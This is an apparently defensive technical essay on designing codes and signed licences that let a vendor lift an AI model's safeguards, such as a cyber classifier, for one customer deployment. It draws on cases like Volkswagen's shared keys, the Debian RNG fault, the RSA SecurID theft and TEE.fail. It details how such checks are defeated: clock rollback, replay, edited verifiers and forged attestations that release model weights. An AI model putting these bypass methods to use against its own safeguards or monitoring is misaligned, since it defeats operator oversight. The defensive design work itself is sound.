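Volkswagen Group put the same few keys into millions of cars, and the result was the one given in the top row of the table. *Lock It and Still Lose It* (Garcia, Oswald and colleagues, 2016) studied the remote controls that lock and unlock car doors. When a driver presses a button, the remote sends a radio message containing its identification number, the button pressed and a counter that rises with every press. The car accepts the message if it recognises the number and the counter is higher than the last one it received, so a thief can't simply record a message and play it back later. Encryption is meant to stop the thief from composing a new message with a higher counter.

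The researchers found at least seven such schemes in the group's cars and analysed the four that covered the most vehicles.

| Scheme | Approximate model years | Method | Secret key |
|---|---|---|---|
| VW-1 | until 2005 | A fixed scrambling recipe | None |
| VW-2 | from 2004 | The AUT64 cipher | One worldwide |
| VW-3 | from 2006 | The AUT64 cipher | One worldwide, different from VW-2's |
| VW-4 | 2009 to 2016 | The XTEA cipher | One worldwide |

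Anyone who learned the recipe for VW-1 could use it, the same fault the Huawei modems had. The later ciphers were much better. AUT64's key has an effective length of about 92 bits and XTEA's has 128, and Garcia and colleagues did not try to search for either key.

They looked for the keys inside the hardware instead. Reading the program in an older remote's chip would have required microscope equipment they didn't have, so they bought the electronic control units that receive the signal inside the car and copied out the software with standard programming tools. They searched it for number patterns typical of ciphers and found the algorithms and the keys. The remote was fairly hard to read, but this gave little protection because the car contained the same secret.

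With the right worldwide key, a thief needs to record only one press of the button, from up to 100 metres away. He decrypts the message, reads the identification number and counter, and can then lock or unlock that car as often as he likes. The researchers spent about $40 building a battery-powered device that records and sends the signals. The owner might notice only that the real remote needs a second press, or stops working until it is resynchronised. The attack doesn't start the engine, which has a separate electronic lock, though other researchers had broken many of those too.

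The Volkswagen Group sold almost 100 million cars between 2002 and 2015. Garcia and colleagues wrote that some of these used other schemes, but that they had strong indications that the vast majority were vulnerable. This is an estimate based on the designs they found and the cars they tried, not a count. They confirmed the attack on a range of Volkswagen, Audi, Seat and Škoda models, including an Audi Q3 from model year 2016, and didn't examine luxury brands such as Porsche in detail.

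Volkswagen acknowledged the flaws, and the researchers agreed not to publish the keys. The company said its latest generation of vehicles used individual keys. Fixing an older car required updating or replacing both its control unit and its remotes, which the researchers thought unlikely to happen soon. The researchers could only recommend that owners with valuables in the car use the mechanical lock instead of the remote.

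Over some 20 years, Volkswagen improved the cipher twice but kept making the mistake of sharing keys worldwide. Using several such keys instead of one helped only a little. If the AI vendor divided its 2,000 deployments equally among three shared keys, dismantling one machine would still expose about 667 of them.

Individual keys also fail if the receiver has to compute them. KeeLoq, a system used mostly in garage-door openers, derived keys inside the receiver, and in 2008 researchers broke it by taking physical measurements of the receiver during the derivation. The issuer should derive the keys and install only the results.

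Garcia and colleagues also examined Hitag2, a scheme in cars from Renault, Ford, Opel and others. Each car apparently had its own key, but the cipher was weak and the key was only 48 bits long. A laptop recovered a car's key from four to eight recorded button presses, usually in under ten minutes. HMAC should prevent this kind of attack, in which a few valid codes reveal the key. Even so, a Hitag2 thief has to repeat the attack for each car, whereas a Volkswagen thief can reuse a key that somebody extracted once.

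### The UK's rule on passwords made from serial numbers

British law distinguishes between keyed and unkeyed derivation for some products. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), in force since 29 April 2024, prohibits per-product passwords that are "based on or derived from unique product identifiers, such as serial numbers", unless they are derived using encryption or keyed hashing that good industry practice accepts. The regulations also ban passwords that count upwards, such as "password1" and "password2".

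The regulations define keyed hashing as a calculation whose result nobody can guess or reproduce without both the input and a secret key. They measure good practice by what a skilled and experienced cryptographer would do. HMAC with a strong key kept at the factory should easily meet this standard. The regulations don't specify where the manufacturer may keep the key, so a router maker might claim that a constant stored in every unit qualifies because he intended it to be secret, though a skilled cryptographer would probably disagree.

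A separate clause bans passwords derived from "publicly available information", with no exception for keyed hashing. It probably doesn't apply to product identifiers, which have their own clause. Read literally, it could cover a serial number on the outside of a box, but that would leave the exception for serial numbers with little purpose.

Under the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, the rule covers only products that businesses make available to UK consumers and that can connect to the internet or a network. The regulations exempt most desktop and laptop computers, and tablets that can't use a mobile network. In Great Britain they also exempt cars, so the rule wouldn't have applied to Volkswagen's remotes.

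The regulations don't mention AI models. A model on a provider's own servers isn't a product of this kind, and neither is one that a vendor supplies only to companies for their data centres. The rule also excludes cryptographic keys and API keys, the latter of which many AI customers rely on.

It might apply to a consumer device such as a smart speaker with a model already installed, because it covers pre-installed software as well as hardware. Even then, it isn't clear whether a code for lifting the model's safeguards would count as a password, because the regulations list things that are not passwords but don't define the term.

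## Random codes kept in a central store, compared with derived codes

If a vendor derives all its codes from one master key, anyone who steals that key can derive every code. The vendor needs no master key if it instead chooses each code at random and records it in a central store, as Samsung and Motorola did for handsets. Security then depends on the quality of the random generator, the length of the codes and who can access the store.

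### Issuing, checking and revoking a code

The vendor with 2,000 deployments again wants to let D-0417 run without its cyber classifier for the last three months of 2026. With random codes, it takes these steps:

1. Its server asks the operating system's cryptographic random generator for 128 bits.
2. The server shows the customer the result once, as a string of letters and digits, over an encrypted connection to a logged-in account.
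3. It stores a hash of the code beside the deployment, the scope and the expiry date, and erases the code itself.
4. Each time D-0417 presents the code, the verifier hashes it, fetches D-0417's record, compares the hashes and checks the scope and date.
5. To revoke the code, the vendor deletes the record, and the next check fails.

The random function in step 1 needs to be cryptographic. Most programming languages also have an ordinary one for games and simulations, but someone who sees enough of its output can often calculate what comes next.

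If the customer loses the code, the vendor can't recover it, because the vendor stored only the hash. Instead, the vendor deletes the old record and draws a new code. Because the new code is random, it will differ from the old one without the issue number that a derived code would need.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) contain rules for a similar kind of code, the "look-up secret", which an issuer generates, gives to the user and accepts only once. NIST wrote the rules for people logging in to online services, but the storage problem is the same. Issuers must generate the codes with an approved random generator and store only hashes of them. If a code has less than 112 bits of entropy, they must also use a deliberately slow hashing method and add a salt. A salt is a value that differs from record to record, so an attacker has to search for each code separately. The random number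 in Nokia's SL3 has the same effect.

Hashing protects the codes from an intruder who can read the store, but one who can write to it can make up a code, hash it and insert the result. For passwords, NIST recommends an additional keyed hash, with the key kept away from the database and preferably inside an HSM. The vendor could do the same here and include the deployment, scope and expiry date in the calculation. The intruder then couldn't create a valid record without the key, and a record copied from another deployment would fail verification. The vendor would again have a secret key to protect, but a thief who had only that key couldn't compute anybody's code from it.

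If the vendor restores the store from last week's backup after a fault, every code it has revoked since then will start working again. The vendor needs a separate log of revocations so that it can repeat them.

### The Debian fault of 2008

A random generator can fail badly while its output still looks random. Launchpad's *Predictable random number generator in openssl* reproduces a warning from Debian, a free operating system, that Luciano Bello had found OpenSSL's random numbers to be predictable because of a faulty change Debian had made. Many programs use OpenSSL, a software library, to generate keys. The security record *CVE-2008-0166* (2008) from Ubuntu, a related operating system, dates publication to 13 May 2008. By then the fault had been producing weak keys for about 20 months.

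Software generators stretch an unpredictable starting value into a long stream of numbers. According to the Debian Wiki, an unaffected copy of OpenSSL started from both random data supplied by the operating system and the process ID, the number the system gives each running program. Debian's version used only the process ID, which could be anything from 1 to 32,767. The output also depended on which of three processor families the computer used. That made 3 × 32,767 = 98,301 possible streams, or about 16.6 bits of entropy, however long the key was.

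Anyone could therefore generate the possible keys in advance, and people soon published lists of them. Debian also distributed lists so that computers could recognise and refuse weak keys. Besides updating the software, everyone who had made a key on an affected machine had to replace it. DSA signing keys were at risk even if a sound machine had made them, because each DSA signature needs a fresh random number. The fault also made the passwords suggested by a password manager called pwsafe guessable, so users had to change them all.

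If the AI vendor had generated its codes on such a machine, D-0417's code would be 128 bits long but would have only 32,767 possible values for that type of processor. An attacker making one guess a second could try them all in about nine hours.

Drawing all 2,000 codes in a single run would be worse. A customer with one genuine code could generate all 32,767 streams on his own computer, find the one that contains his code and read off the other 1,999. The codes would be no safer than the ones Nokia computed from IMEIs.

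The vendor might not notice the fault, because each code would look fine and standard statistical tests would probably pass. If the vendor had restarted the program for each code, with process IDs scattered at random, it could expect about 61 matching pairs among 2,000 codes, whereas a sound generator would practically never produce one. Checking for duplicates is quick and worth doing, but it would miss the fault if a single run had generated all the codes, because they would all differ. The vendor should also record which machine and software version generated each code, so that it can tell which codes to replace if somebody later reports a fault in the generator.

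### How long the code must be

A random eight-digit code has 8 × log₂10 = 26.6 bits of entropy, which is too little once an attacker has copied the store and can test guesses on his own computers. The table shows how long he would need to try every code at ten billion hashes a second, roughly nine times the speed reported for one graphics card against Nokia's SL3 lock in 2012. On average he would find a code in half that time.

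| Random code | Entropy | Time to try every code |
|---|---|---|
| 8 digits | 26.6 bits | 0.01 seconds |
| 15 digits, as in SL3 | 49.8 bits | 28 hours |
| 16 digits, ETSI's maximum | 53.2 bits | 12 days |
| 64 random bits | 64 bits | 58 years |
| 112 random bits | 112 bits | about 10¹⁶ years |
| 128 random bits | 128 bits | about 10²¹ years |

An attacker with a thousand such machines would cut the fifty-eight years to three weeks. At 128 bits, neither extra machines nor a large store makes a practical difference. An attacker who can test each guess against a million unsalted hashes at once would still need about 10¹⁵ years to find one of the codes.

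Making each hash 100,000 times slower to compute would stretch the search of all eight-digit codes to only about 17 minutes.

A 128-bit code is tedious to type but manageable. Leaving out the easily confused characters I, O, 0 and 1 leaves 32 letters and digits, and a code of 26 such characters carries 130 bits. In most cases software can handle the code, and nobody will have to read it aloud.

Guessing online is much harder. If the verifier allows ten tries, an attacker's chance against an eight-digit code is 10 in 100 million, or one in ten million. That protects a single customer well, but an attacker who doesn't care which deployment he unlocks can try ten codes on each. Across a million deployments, he can expect 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1 successes, or roughly a one-in-ten chance of unlocking at least one. If the failure count resets every day, he can expect a success about every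 ten days. Ten million failed requests a day should attract attention, though perhaps not if he spreads them over months and thousands of internet addresses.

NIST allows up to 100 consecutive failures before a service must disable the credential. If the same attacker makes 100 guesses at each of a million eight-digit codes, he can expect one success. With six-digit codes, the shortest look-up secrets the guidelines permit, he can expect 100. The guidelines also recommend resetting the failure count when the real user logs in, so an attacker who makes only a few guesses between a customer's logins may never reach the limit.

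The way the verifier searches the store also affects how easily a code can be guessed. In step 4, the verifier fetches the record for a named deployment and compares one hash. A programmer might instead have it search the whole store for any record that matches the code, so that the customer doesn't have to send an identifier. With a million eight-digit codes in the store, about one guess in a hundred would then match somebody's code. A limit on tries per deployment wouldn't work, because the guesses wouldn't be tied to a deployment.

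A lockout that disables a deployment after, say, ten wrong codes also lets anyone who knows the deployment's public identifier disable it. NIST suggests delays that grow from 30 seconds up to an hour, and tests to detect automated requests. With 128-bit codes, the vendor can omit the lockout because no feasible number of online guesses will succeed, but it should still slow down repeated failures and investigate them.

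### The theft from RSA in 2011

RSA Security, a US company that shares its name with the signature method, sold small devices called SecurID tokens to businesses and governments. A token displays a six-digit number that changes about once a minute, and an employee types this number to log in, usually along with a PIN. Each token contains a secret called a seed, from which it calculates the numbers.

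Sophos explains that the login server holds the same seeds and repeats the calculation to check what the employee typed. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* contrasts this with look-up secrets. A look-up code is created in advance, so the verifier can check it by comparing hashes. With a token, the verifier has to calculate each number independently, so it needs the seed itself and can't use a hash of it.

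On 17 March 2011, RSA told customers in an open letter that attackers had taken information about SecurID from its systems. RSA was confident that this information "does not enable a successful direct attack" on its customers, but warned that it could be used to weaken SecurID's protection as part of a broader attack. RSA's parent company, EMC (2011), told investors in a filing about the letter that it didn't expect a material effect on its results.

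RSA didn't say what the attackers had stolen. Computerwoche's *Is it time for RSA to open up about SecurID hack?* reported that they appeared to have reached the database of seeds. Someone with a token's seed could calculate the code it would display at any moment, but would still have to find out which of about 40 million tokens the victim carried, and learn the PIN if there was one. These extra steps would explain why RSA spoke of a broader attack, although neither the letter nor the chairman's later account to Congress confirmed that seeds were taken.

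In May, intruders attacked the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said that RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attack was connected with the data stolen in March, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Accounts differ on how far the intruders got. eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack* (2011) says that they got past SecurID and into the network but compromised no information. Coviello (2011) told a committee of Congress that October, in *Written Testimony*, that RSA knew of only one attack in which the stolen information had played a part, and that the target had called it unsuccessful. The known damage to customers was therefore small, though a customer might not have noticed or reported a successful attack.

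Replacing the tokens was a much larger job. The seed in a token can't be changed, so RSA had to supply new devices, according to Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*. RSA gave priority to defence companies, then extended the offer to other customers on 6 June, nearly twelve weeks after the first letter. Coviello said that RSA was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", according to *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011).

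Dark Reading's *RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million* reports that RSA ultimately offered new tokens only to the third of its customers who used SecurID to protect intellectual property and corporate networks. RSA offered extra monitoring to the other two-thirds, who mostly used SecurID to protect consumers' financial transactions.

Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID* reports that EMC spent the $66 million on token replacement and transaction monitoring. The final cost may have been lower. StorageNewsletter's *EMC*, on the company's mid-2012 results, reports that EMC released an excess in its reserve for RSA equal to about 0.1% of that year's expected revenue of $22 billion, or roughly $22 million.

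An AI vendor that stores only hashes of 128-bit codes would lose much less in a similar theft. The thief would get a list of customers and their permissions but no working codes. The list would embarrass the vendor and might help the thief trick customers. If the vendor checks codes on its own server, it could also cancel all 2,000 the same day and issue new ones without shipping anything.

Some vendors can't avoid keeping readable secrets, because their verifiers calculate codes as SecurID's did. If the calculation happens on the customer's server, the vendor can delete its copy of each secret after delivery. A customer who loses the secret will then need a new one, but deleting the vendor's copies still seems worthwhile because it removes such a valuable target.

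### Bribed employees at AT&T

AT&T sold phones at a discount or on instalments and locked them to its network. Muhammad Fahd unlocked nearly two million of them by paying the company's staff, and neither hashing nor long codes would have stopped him. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* describes how the fraud worked.

In June or July 2012, Fahd contacted an AT&T employee on Facebook under the name Frank Zhang. He offered the employee large sums to unlock phones secretly and to recruit colleagues. The employees worked at a call centre in Bothell, Washington, and used their ordinary AT&T logins to unlock phones for customers who weren't entitled to have them unlocked. To hide the bribes, they set up fake businesses with bank accounts and wrote an invoice for every deposit.

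In spring 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made this harder. Fahd hired a programmer to write malware for it. The employees supplied confidential details of AT&T's computers and procedures, and installed software that recorded more details and other employees' network logins. The programmer used this information to adapt the malware to the system. Eventually Fahd, who was in Pakistan, could unlock phones without an employee handling each one.

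The scheme lasted seven years. In a forensic analysis, AT&T counted 1,900,033 fraudulently unlocked phones, an average of more than 700 a day. The company put its loss from customers who stopped paying for those phones at $201,497,430.94, about $106 per phone. Fahd pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay $200,620,698. Courts had already ordered the bribed employees to repay the remaining $876,732.94.

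Stored and derived codes are equally vulnerable to an attack like this, because the request comes through the issuer's own system from an authorised login. An HSM would protect the master key but still compute a code for each request. Requiring a second employee to approve every unlock would have made bribery more expensive, though malware that steals colleagues' logins might let the attacker give the second approval too.

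Comparing records might have worked better. AT&T knew which phones it had unlocked and which customers still owed money, so comparing the two lists nightly should have revealed unlocked phones that hadn't been paid for. An AI vendor can likewise check every active code in its store against an approved application, and have someone outside the team that issues codes investigate any without a match. It should also count the codes issued under each employee's login, so that someone investigates if a clerk who normally approves five a day approves 700.

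### Choosing between derived and random codes

Random codes work best when the model runs on the vendor's own servers. The verifier can check the store at every use, so the vendor can withdraw one code immediately without affecting anyone else. The store also lists every code that should exist. With derived codes, by contrast, someone who steals the master key can compute valid codes that won't appear in any record until the thief uses them.

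A vendor using derived codes could fix this by keeping a register of the codes it has issued and rejecting any others. It would then have to run a central store as well as protect a master key. It would gain little beyond being able to recompute a lost code, and generating a new random one is just as easy.

Derived codes work best when the verifier can't reach the vendor, as on a ship or in a laboratory with no outside network connection. The vendor can keep its master key in an HSM, compute a code for next month when the customer asks, and read it out over the telephone. The verifier can then check the code by itself.

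Random codes can also work offline if the vendor installs their hashes in advance. With three scopes and 36 monthly periods, 2,000 machines need 216,000 codes. The vendor can't give customers the codes for future months yet, so it must keep readable copies, which would be as attractive to a thief as RSA's seeds. With derived codes, the vendor needs to protect only the master key.

Derived codes also suit very large numbers of short-lived permissions. A million deployments with a new code every hour would add 24 million records a day to a central store. With derived codes, the vendor could compute each code when it needs it and store none.

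The table assumes a strong master key for the derived codes, and 128-bit random codes that the vendor stores as hashes.

| | Derived codes | Random codes in a central store |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider tries to derive a code from an identifier | Impractical without the master key | Impossible if the random generator is sound |
| A thief copies the issuer's secret | He can compute every code until the issuer replaces the key | There is no master key, and the hashes don't reveal the codes |
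| An insider abuses his access | He can make codes, perhaps without leaving a record | He can issue codes or alter the store, but each code needs a record |
| The verifier is offline | It can check codes using its own key or stored hashes | It needs hashes in advance, and the issuer must keep future codes readable |
| The issuer loses its database | Codes still work, but the list of revoked codes is gone | All codes fail until the issuer restores a backup or issues new ones |
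| The issuer revokes one code | It must inform the verifier or wait for the period to end | It deletes one record |
| Running cost | Low, mainly for guarding one key | Higher, because every check needs a working store |

The drawback in the last row is mostly about reliability, since a million records of 200 bytes each take up only 200 megabytes. If the store goes down, the verifier must refuse every code, and customers who have paid for the relaxed model will get the restricted one. A verifier can cache recent responses for a few minutes to cover short interruptions, but a revoked code may then keep working for that long.

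If the verifier can reach the store whenever it checks a code, the vendor should use random codes of at least 128 bits and store only their hashes. If it can't, the vendor should derive the codes from a master key and give each machine either hashes of its own codes or a key that works only for that machine. A vendor whose customers include both cases can use both designs, as long as its online service doesn't accept the derived codes. Otherwise someone who stole the master key could unlock the hosted model too.

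## Signed licences for models that run on customers' hardware

A verifier can check a signed licence offline using only the vendor's public key. The machine's owner can read that key but can't make licences with it. To check derived codes offline, the verifier would have to store either a secret key, which the owner could extract, or hashes of codes planned in advance.

If the customer replaces the public key with his own, he can sign himself any licence he likes. Phones face the same risk. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Device state*, only the manufacturer knows the private key, and the phone keeps the public key where nobody can tamper with it, typically in read-only storage.

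AI companies have begun to need something like these licences. In December 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced that companies could run Claude in their own data centres, on equipment that AWS installs and manages (Infobae, *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos*, 2026). Google Cloud already supplies Gemini models to customers with air-gapped machines, which have no outside connection.

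### An example licence

The customer at D-0417 again has permission to run the model without its cyber classifier for the last three months of 2026. The vendor grants the permission thirty days at a time, so that it can end it early by not renewing. The first licence might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Serial number | L-088213 |
| Deployment | D-0417 |
| Model | Version 4.2, and the hash of its weights |
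| Safeguards lifted | Cyber classifier only |
| Valid | 1 to 30 October 2026 |
| Signing key | Vendor key 7 |
| Signature | 64 bytes, computed from everything above |

The model field stops the customer from using the licence on version 5, which may be more dangerous without its classifier. The serial number lets the vendor cancel this licence without affecting any other.

1. **Issue.** The vendor's signing server writes the fields in a fixed layout, hashes them and signs the hash with the private key.
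2. **Delivery.** The vendor sends the customer the file by email or on a memory stick. It doesn't have to keep the file secret, because the licence names one deployment.
3. **Check.** The verifier hashes the fields and checks the signature with the public key. Only then does it compare the deployment, model, dates and serial number with its own records. If anything doesn't match, the classifier stays on.
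4. **Expiry.** After 30 October the verifier turns the classifier back on, and the model keeps running. The verifier should repeat the check every hour or so, since a machine that checks only at start-up could keep an expired licence for as long as nobody restarts it.

As with derived codes, another customer could copy the file and change their machine's identifier to D-0417. The vendor can prevent this by putting a different private key into a chip in each machine and including the matching public key in the licence. The verifier then sends the chip a random number to sign and checks the signature against that public key, which fails on a machine that has only copied the identifier.

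Signed licences are longer than derived codes. A clerk can read out a 26-character code over the telephone, but a licence's signature alone would take 103 characters in the same alphabet, so the licence usually has to be sent as a file.

### Replay and the random challenge

In a replay attack, someone records a valid message and presents it again later. Presenting licence L-088213 twice in October does no harm, because it is valid all month. Replay matters when a licence should work only once, such as for a single afternoon's security test, or when the owner can make the machine's clock show October after the month has ended.

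To prevent replay, the verifier generates a fresh random number, called a challenge or nonce, which the customer sends to the vendor with the licence request. The vendor includes the challenge in the licence before signing it. The verifier accepts the licence only if it contains the latest challenge, then erases that challenge so that the licence can't be used again.

Google built this for Android Things, its system for connected devices, and even called the result an "unlock credential". In Google's *libavb_atx*, the device issues a 16-byte challenge, and the credential that answers it contains two certificates and a signature. The device checks that:

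- its built-in root key vouches for an intermediate key;
- the intermediate key vouches for an unlock key, for this product and for the purpose of unlocking;
- the unlock key signed the most recent challenge.

The chain lets Google keep the root key locked away and use it rarely. The whole credential is 3,756 bytes long. Later versions of the Android code still include the feature under another name, as Debian's *cert.rs* shows.

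In Google's arrangement, the unlock tool from the Android Open Source Project reads the private unlock key from the user's own computer. That suits a developer unlocking his own products, but an AI customer with such a key could answer every future challenge himself, so an AI vendor should keep the key and sign each licence itself. The vendor should also make sure that the verifier erases each challenge after use. Google's original code kept the last challenge until the device generated another, so it would have accepted the same answer twice.

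The challenge must be unpredictable as well as new. If the owner can guess next month's challenge, he can ask for a licence containing it today, while he is still entitled to one. An early bootloader that used Google's scheme drew its challenges from a software generator, and Luo, in *[iot] Support authenticated unlock*, noted that a hardware generator should replace it. With a generator as weak as Debian's in 2008, a machine would have only 32,767 possible challenges, and an owner who saved old licences could wait for one of their challenges to come up again.

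Chip makers use the same method to control debugging, which lets an engineer read a chip's memory and change what it is doing. Arm's *Authenticated Debug Access Control Specification* (2020) requires the engineer's computer to answer a challenge with a signed token. One test of this design, in Trusted Firmware's *PSA ADAC Scenarios*, requests two challenges in a row and checks that the chip rejects a token signed for the first.

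Arm's permission scheme would suit safeguards well. Each certificate in the chain carries a row of bits, with a 1 for each permission it allows, and the chip grants a permission only if the request and every certificate have a 1 for it. Suppose the three bits stand for lifting the cyber classifier, the biology classifier and monitoring. If the vendor's regional office holds 110 and gives a customer 100, a request for 111 yields 111 AND 110 AND 100 = 100, which lifts only the cyber classifier. The regional office can't grant more than it received. Arm also lets the manufacturer fix some bits permanently, so a vendor could build machines on which no licence can lift monitoring.

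### No network, and a clock the owner controls

A challenge works without a network. Someone at an air-gapped site can copy the 16-byte number onto a memory stick, or read it out as 26 characters, and bring the signed licence back the same way.

Expiry dates are harder to enforce, because an owner whose licence has run out can set the machine's clock back. The verifier can record the latest date the clock has shown and stop working if the clock shows an earlier one, but the owner can restore a copy of the disk from before the record changed. If the verifier runs in a virtual machine, the owner can also save its entire memory just after a licence arrives and restore it later. A fresh challenge doesn't prevent this, because the saved memory contains the old challenge and its accepted answer.

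The record therefore has to be kept where the owner can't rewind it, such as in a hardware counter that only goes up. Some researchers also put the clock out of the owner's reach. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes one such system, Keyfort, which adds timekeeping and protection against restored copies to an isolated area inside the processor.

The vendor can also do without a clock by licensing a number of requests. If D-0417 handles at most 50,000 requests a day, a licence for 1.5 million will last at least thirty days. The verifier subtracts one for each request and turns the classifier back on when the count reaches zero. But a customer who sends only 5,000 requests a day could make this licence last ten months, so the vendor should set the number close to the customer's actual use. Like a date, the remaining count must be protected against someone restoring an older copy of it.

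A more basic problem with offline revocation is that the owner would have to deliver the message that cancels his own licence, and he has no reason to. The vendor can attach its list of cancelled serial numbers to something the owner wants, such as the next licence or a better version of the model. Google's code also stores a minimum version for each kind of key and rejects anything older, which lets the issuer retire a key without listing every licence signed with it. But if a machine receives nothing new, only the expiry date will stop it from accepting a cancelled licence.

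### A one-day licence or a thirty-day licence

Suppose all 2,000 deployments are online, and each verifier requests a new licence when its current one is halfway to expiry. To cut off a customer, the vendor stops renewing that customer's licences and waits for the last one to expire.

| | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences issued per year | 1.46 million | 209,000 | 49,000 |
| Longest outage that interrupts nobody | 12 hours | 3.5 days | 15 days |
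| Average use after the vendor stops renewing | 18 hours | 5.25 days | 22.5 days |
| Longest use after the vendor stops renewing | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |

The number of licences hardly matters, since a server can sign 1.46 million in well under a day, but outages matter more. If every site loses its connection for three days once a year, customers with one-day licences will lose access to the relaxed model for an average of 54 hours each, which adds up to 4,500 days across those customers. Customers with seven-day or thirty-day licences will keep access throughout the outage.

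If the vendor cuts off ten customers a year for misuse, those customers will keep access for a combined 7.5 days with one-day licences, 52.5 days with seven-day licences and 225 days with thirty-day licences. A day of misuse may do far more harm than a day of interrupted service, so the right licence length depends on which safeguard the licence lifts. Seven days seems a sensible default for a cyber classifier at a connected site, and one day is easier to justify for a biology classifier.

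At an air-gapped site, one-day licences would require somebody to carry in a memory stick at least once a day. Delivering thirty one-day licences at once would give the vendor no more control than one thirty-day licence, because it couldn't take any of them back. Air-gapped sites will probably need the longer licence, which is a reason to approve fewer of these sites.

### Petrie's off-switch for AI chips

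Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the licence check into the chips that run AI models. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control something the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block works as follows:

1. When the power comes on, it sets its usage allowance to zero.
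2. It generates a random 128-bit challenge, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that issues licences.
3. It checks the signature on the returned licence with a public key that is part of the circuit, and raises its allowance if the signature is valid.
4. It subtracts one for every operation it performs, and stops when the allowance reaches zero.

The block needs no clock, and switching it off destroys the allowance, so the owner has no old state to restore. A repeated challenge is also practically impossible. Petrie puts the chance that a challenge matches any earlier licence at about 10⁻²⁵, assuming 36 trillion licences. (His own figures multiply to 3.65 trillion, which makes the chance ten times smaller.)

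A block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip.

The large number of blocks is the main defence against physical attack. An attacker might use a laser or a sudden voltage change to make one block skip its check, or cut into its circuit with a focused ion beam, but would have to succeed thousands of times on one chip without damaging the neighbouring circuits. The main design keeps no signing secret on the chip, so an attacker can't extract one. Petrie also considers flaws in the block's logic, calculations routed around the blocks, sabotage at the factory and theft of the signing key. As a precaution, he suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that don't rely on public-key cryptography.

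Petrie proposes a design but didn't build or attack a chip. He notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and even longer to replace the hardware people already own.

Petrie's licence also differs from an unlock credential in that it allows a chip to run any model, with or without a classifier. He mentions licences for particular weights or approved workloads only as future work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes similar proposals, in which a chip slows down or stops when its signed certificate expires.

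An AI vendor could still adopt the fixed public key, the fresh challenge and the allowance that runs down without a clock. The physical protection is harder to adopt, for two reasons. Removing Petrie's security blocks stops the chip from calculating correctly, whereas a model still works without its classifier. Petrie also aims to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so a few unlocked chips would be tolerable, but a would-be attacker may need only one machine with its safeguards off.

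### Making the check release a decryption key

A signature doesn't stop the owner from editing the verifier to accept everything, much as unlockers changed handset firmware. To prevent this, the vendor has to make the model useless without the unedited verifier.

It can do so by encrypting the weights and using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that keeps its memory encrypted and shuts out even the machine's administrator. The process has four steps:

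1. The vendor delivers the encrypted weights together with one package of software that contains the classifier and the verifier.
2. The customer's processor loads the package into the TEE and computes a hash of it.
3. The vendor's key server sends a challenge. The processor signs the challenge and the hash with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. This signed statement is called an attestation.
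4. If the hash matches the approved package, the server sends the key to the weights, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it.

If the owner edits the verifier, the hash changes and the server does not send the key. The owner keeps the encrypted file but can't run the model, so he no longer has a reason to remove the check.

Companies are starting to offer this. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a key server of this kind for proprietary models on customers' premises. OPAQUE, a company that sells such systems, released an open standard for it in September 2026. The standard also lets a model's builder withdraw access later. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that OPAQUE ran the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. But the 91 public tests use made-up certificates and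 skip the check on the graphics processor, so they test only the logic.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and barely slows one with 70 billion.

For machines with no network, the vendor can put the decryption key in the licence file. *Tessera* (2026) proposes a file of this form:

B = Encrypt(device's public key, model key ‖ hash of the approved program)

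Only that device can open the file, because the matching private key is fixed in its chip. The device uses the model key only for the approved program. But the vendor can't take the key back after delivering it, so the protected software has to enforce the expiry date itself, and the clock problem applies here too.

If the vendor has trained a second model to refuse less, as OpenAI did, it can limit the damage by encrypting that model separately and giving the key only to licensed customers. Everyone else could then, at most, turn off the classifiers on the ordinary model.

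### How well protected hardware holds

This approach puts a secret back on the customer's machine, and researchers have extracted such secrets. For *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's memory and its socket and records the encrypted data passing through. They built it for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

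The attack works because these processors encrypt predictably. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted text until the key changes. An attacker can therefore build a dictionary of encrypted values and recognise them when they reappear. Chuang and colleagues watched an Intel processor produce one signature and worked out the processor's attestation key from the values they recognised.

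With that key, the researchers could sign false attestations for any machine. They passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection, and they extracted signing keys from a protected area on AMD's newest server processors. In a vendor's scheme, the key server would accept a false attestation and send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker would have to do this only once, because the decrypted model could then run on any suitable computer without a classifier.

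Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel. That is an obstacle for an intruder in someone else's data centre, but a customer who owns the server already controls its kernel.

The manufacturers don't promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that its protection still doesn't cover them, and Arm's debugging standard excludes them too. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory.

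An attacker may not need to open the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that extracted the secret from which their attestation keys are derived. The published evidence shows that skilled people can break this hardware, but it does not show how often customers try to.

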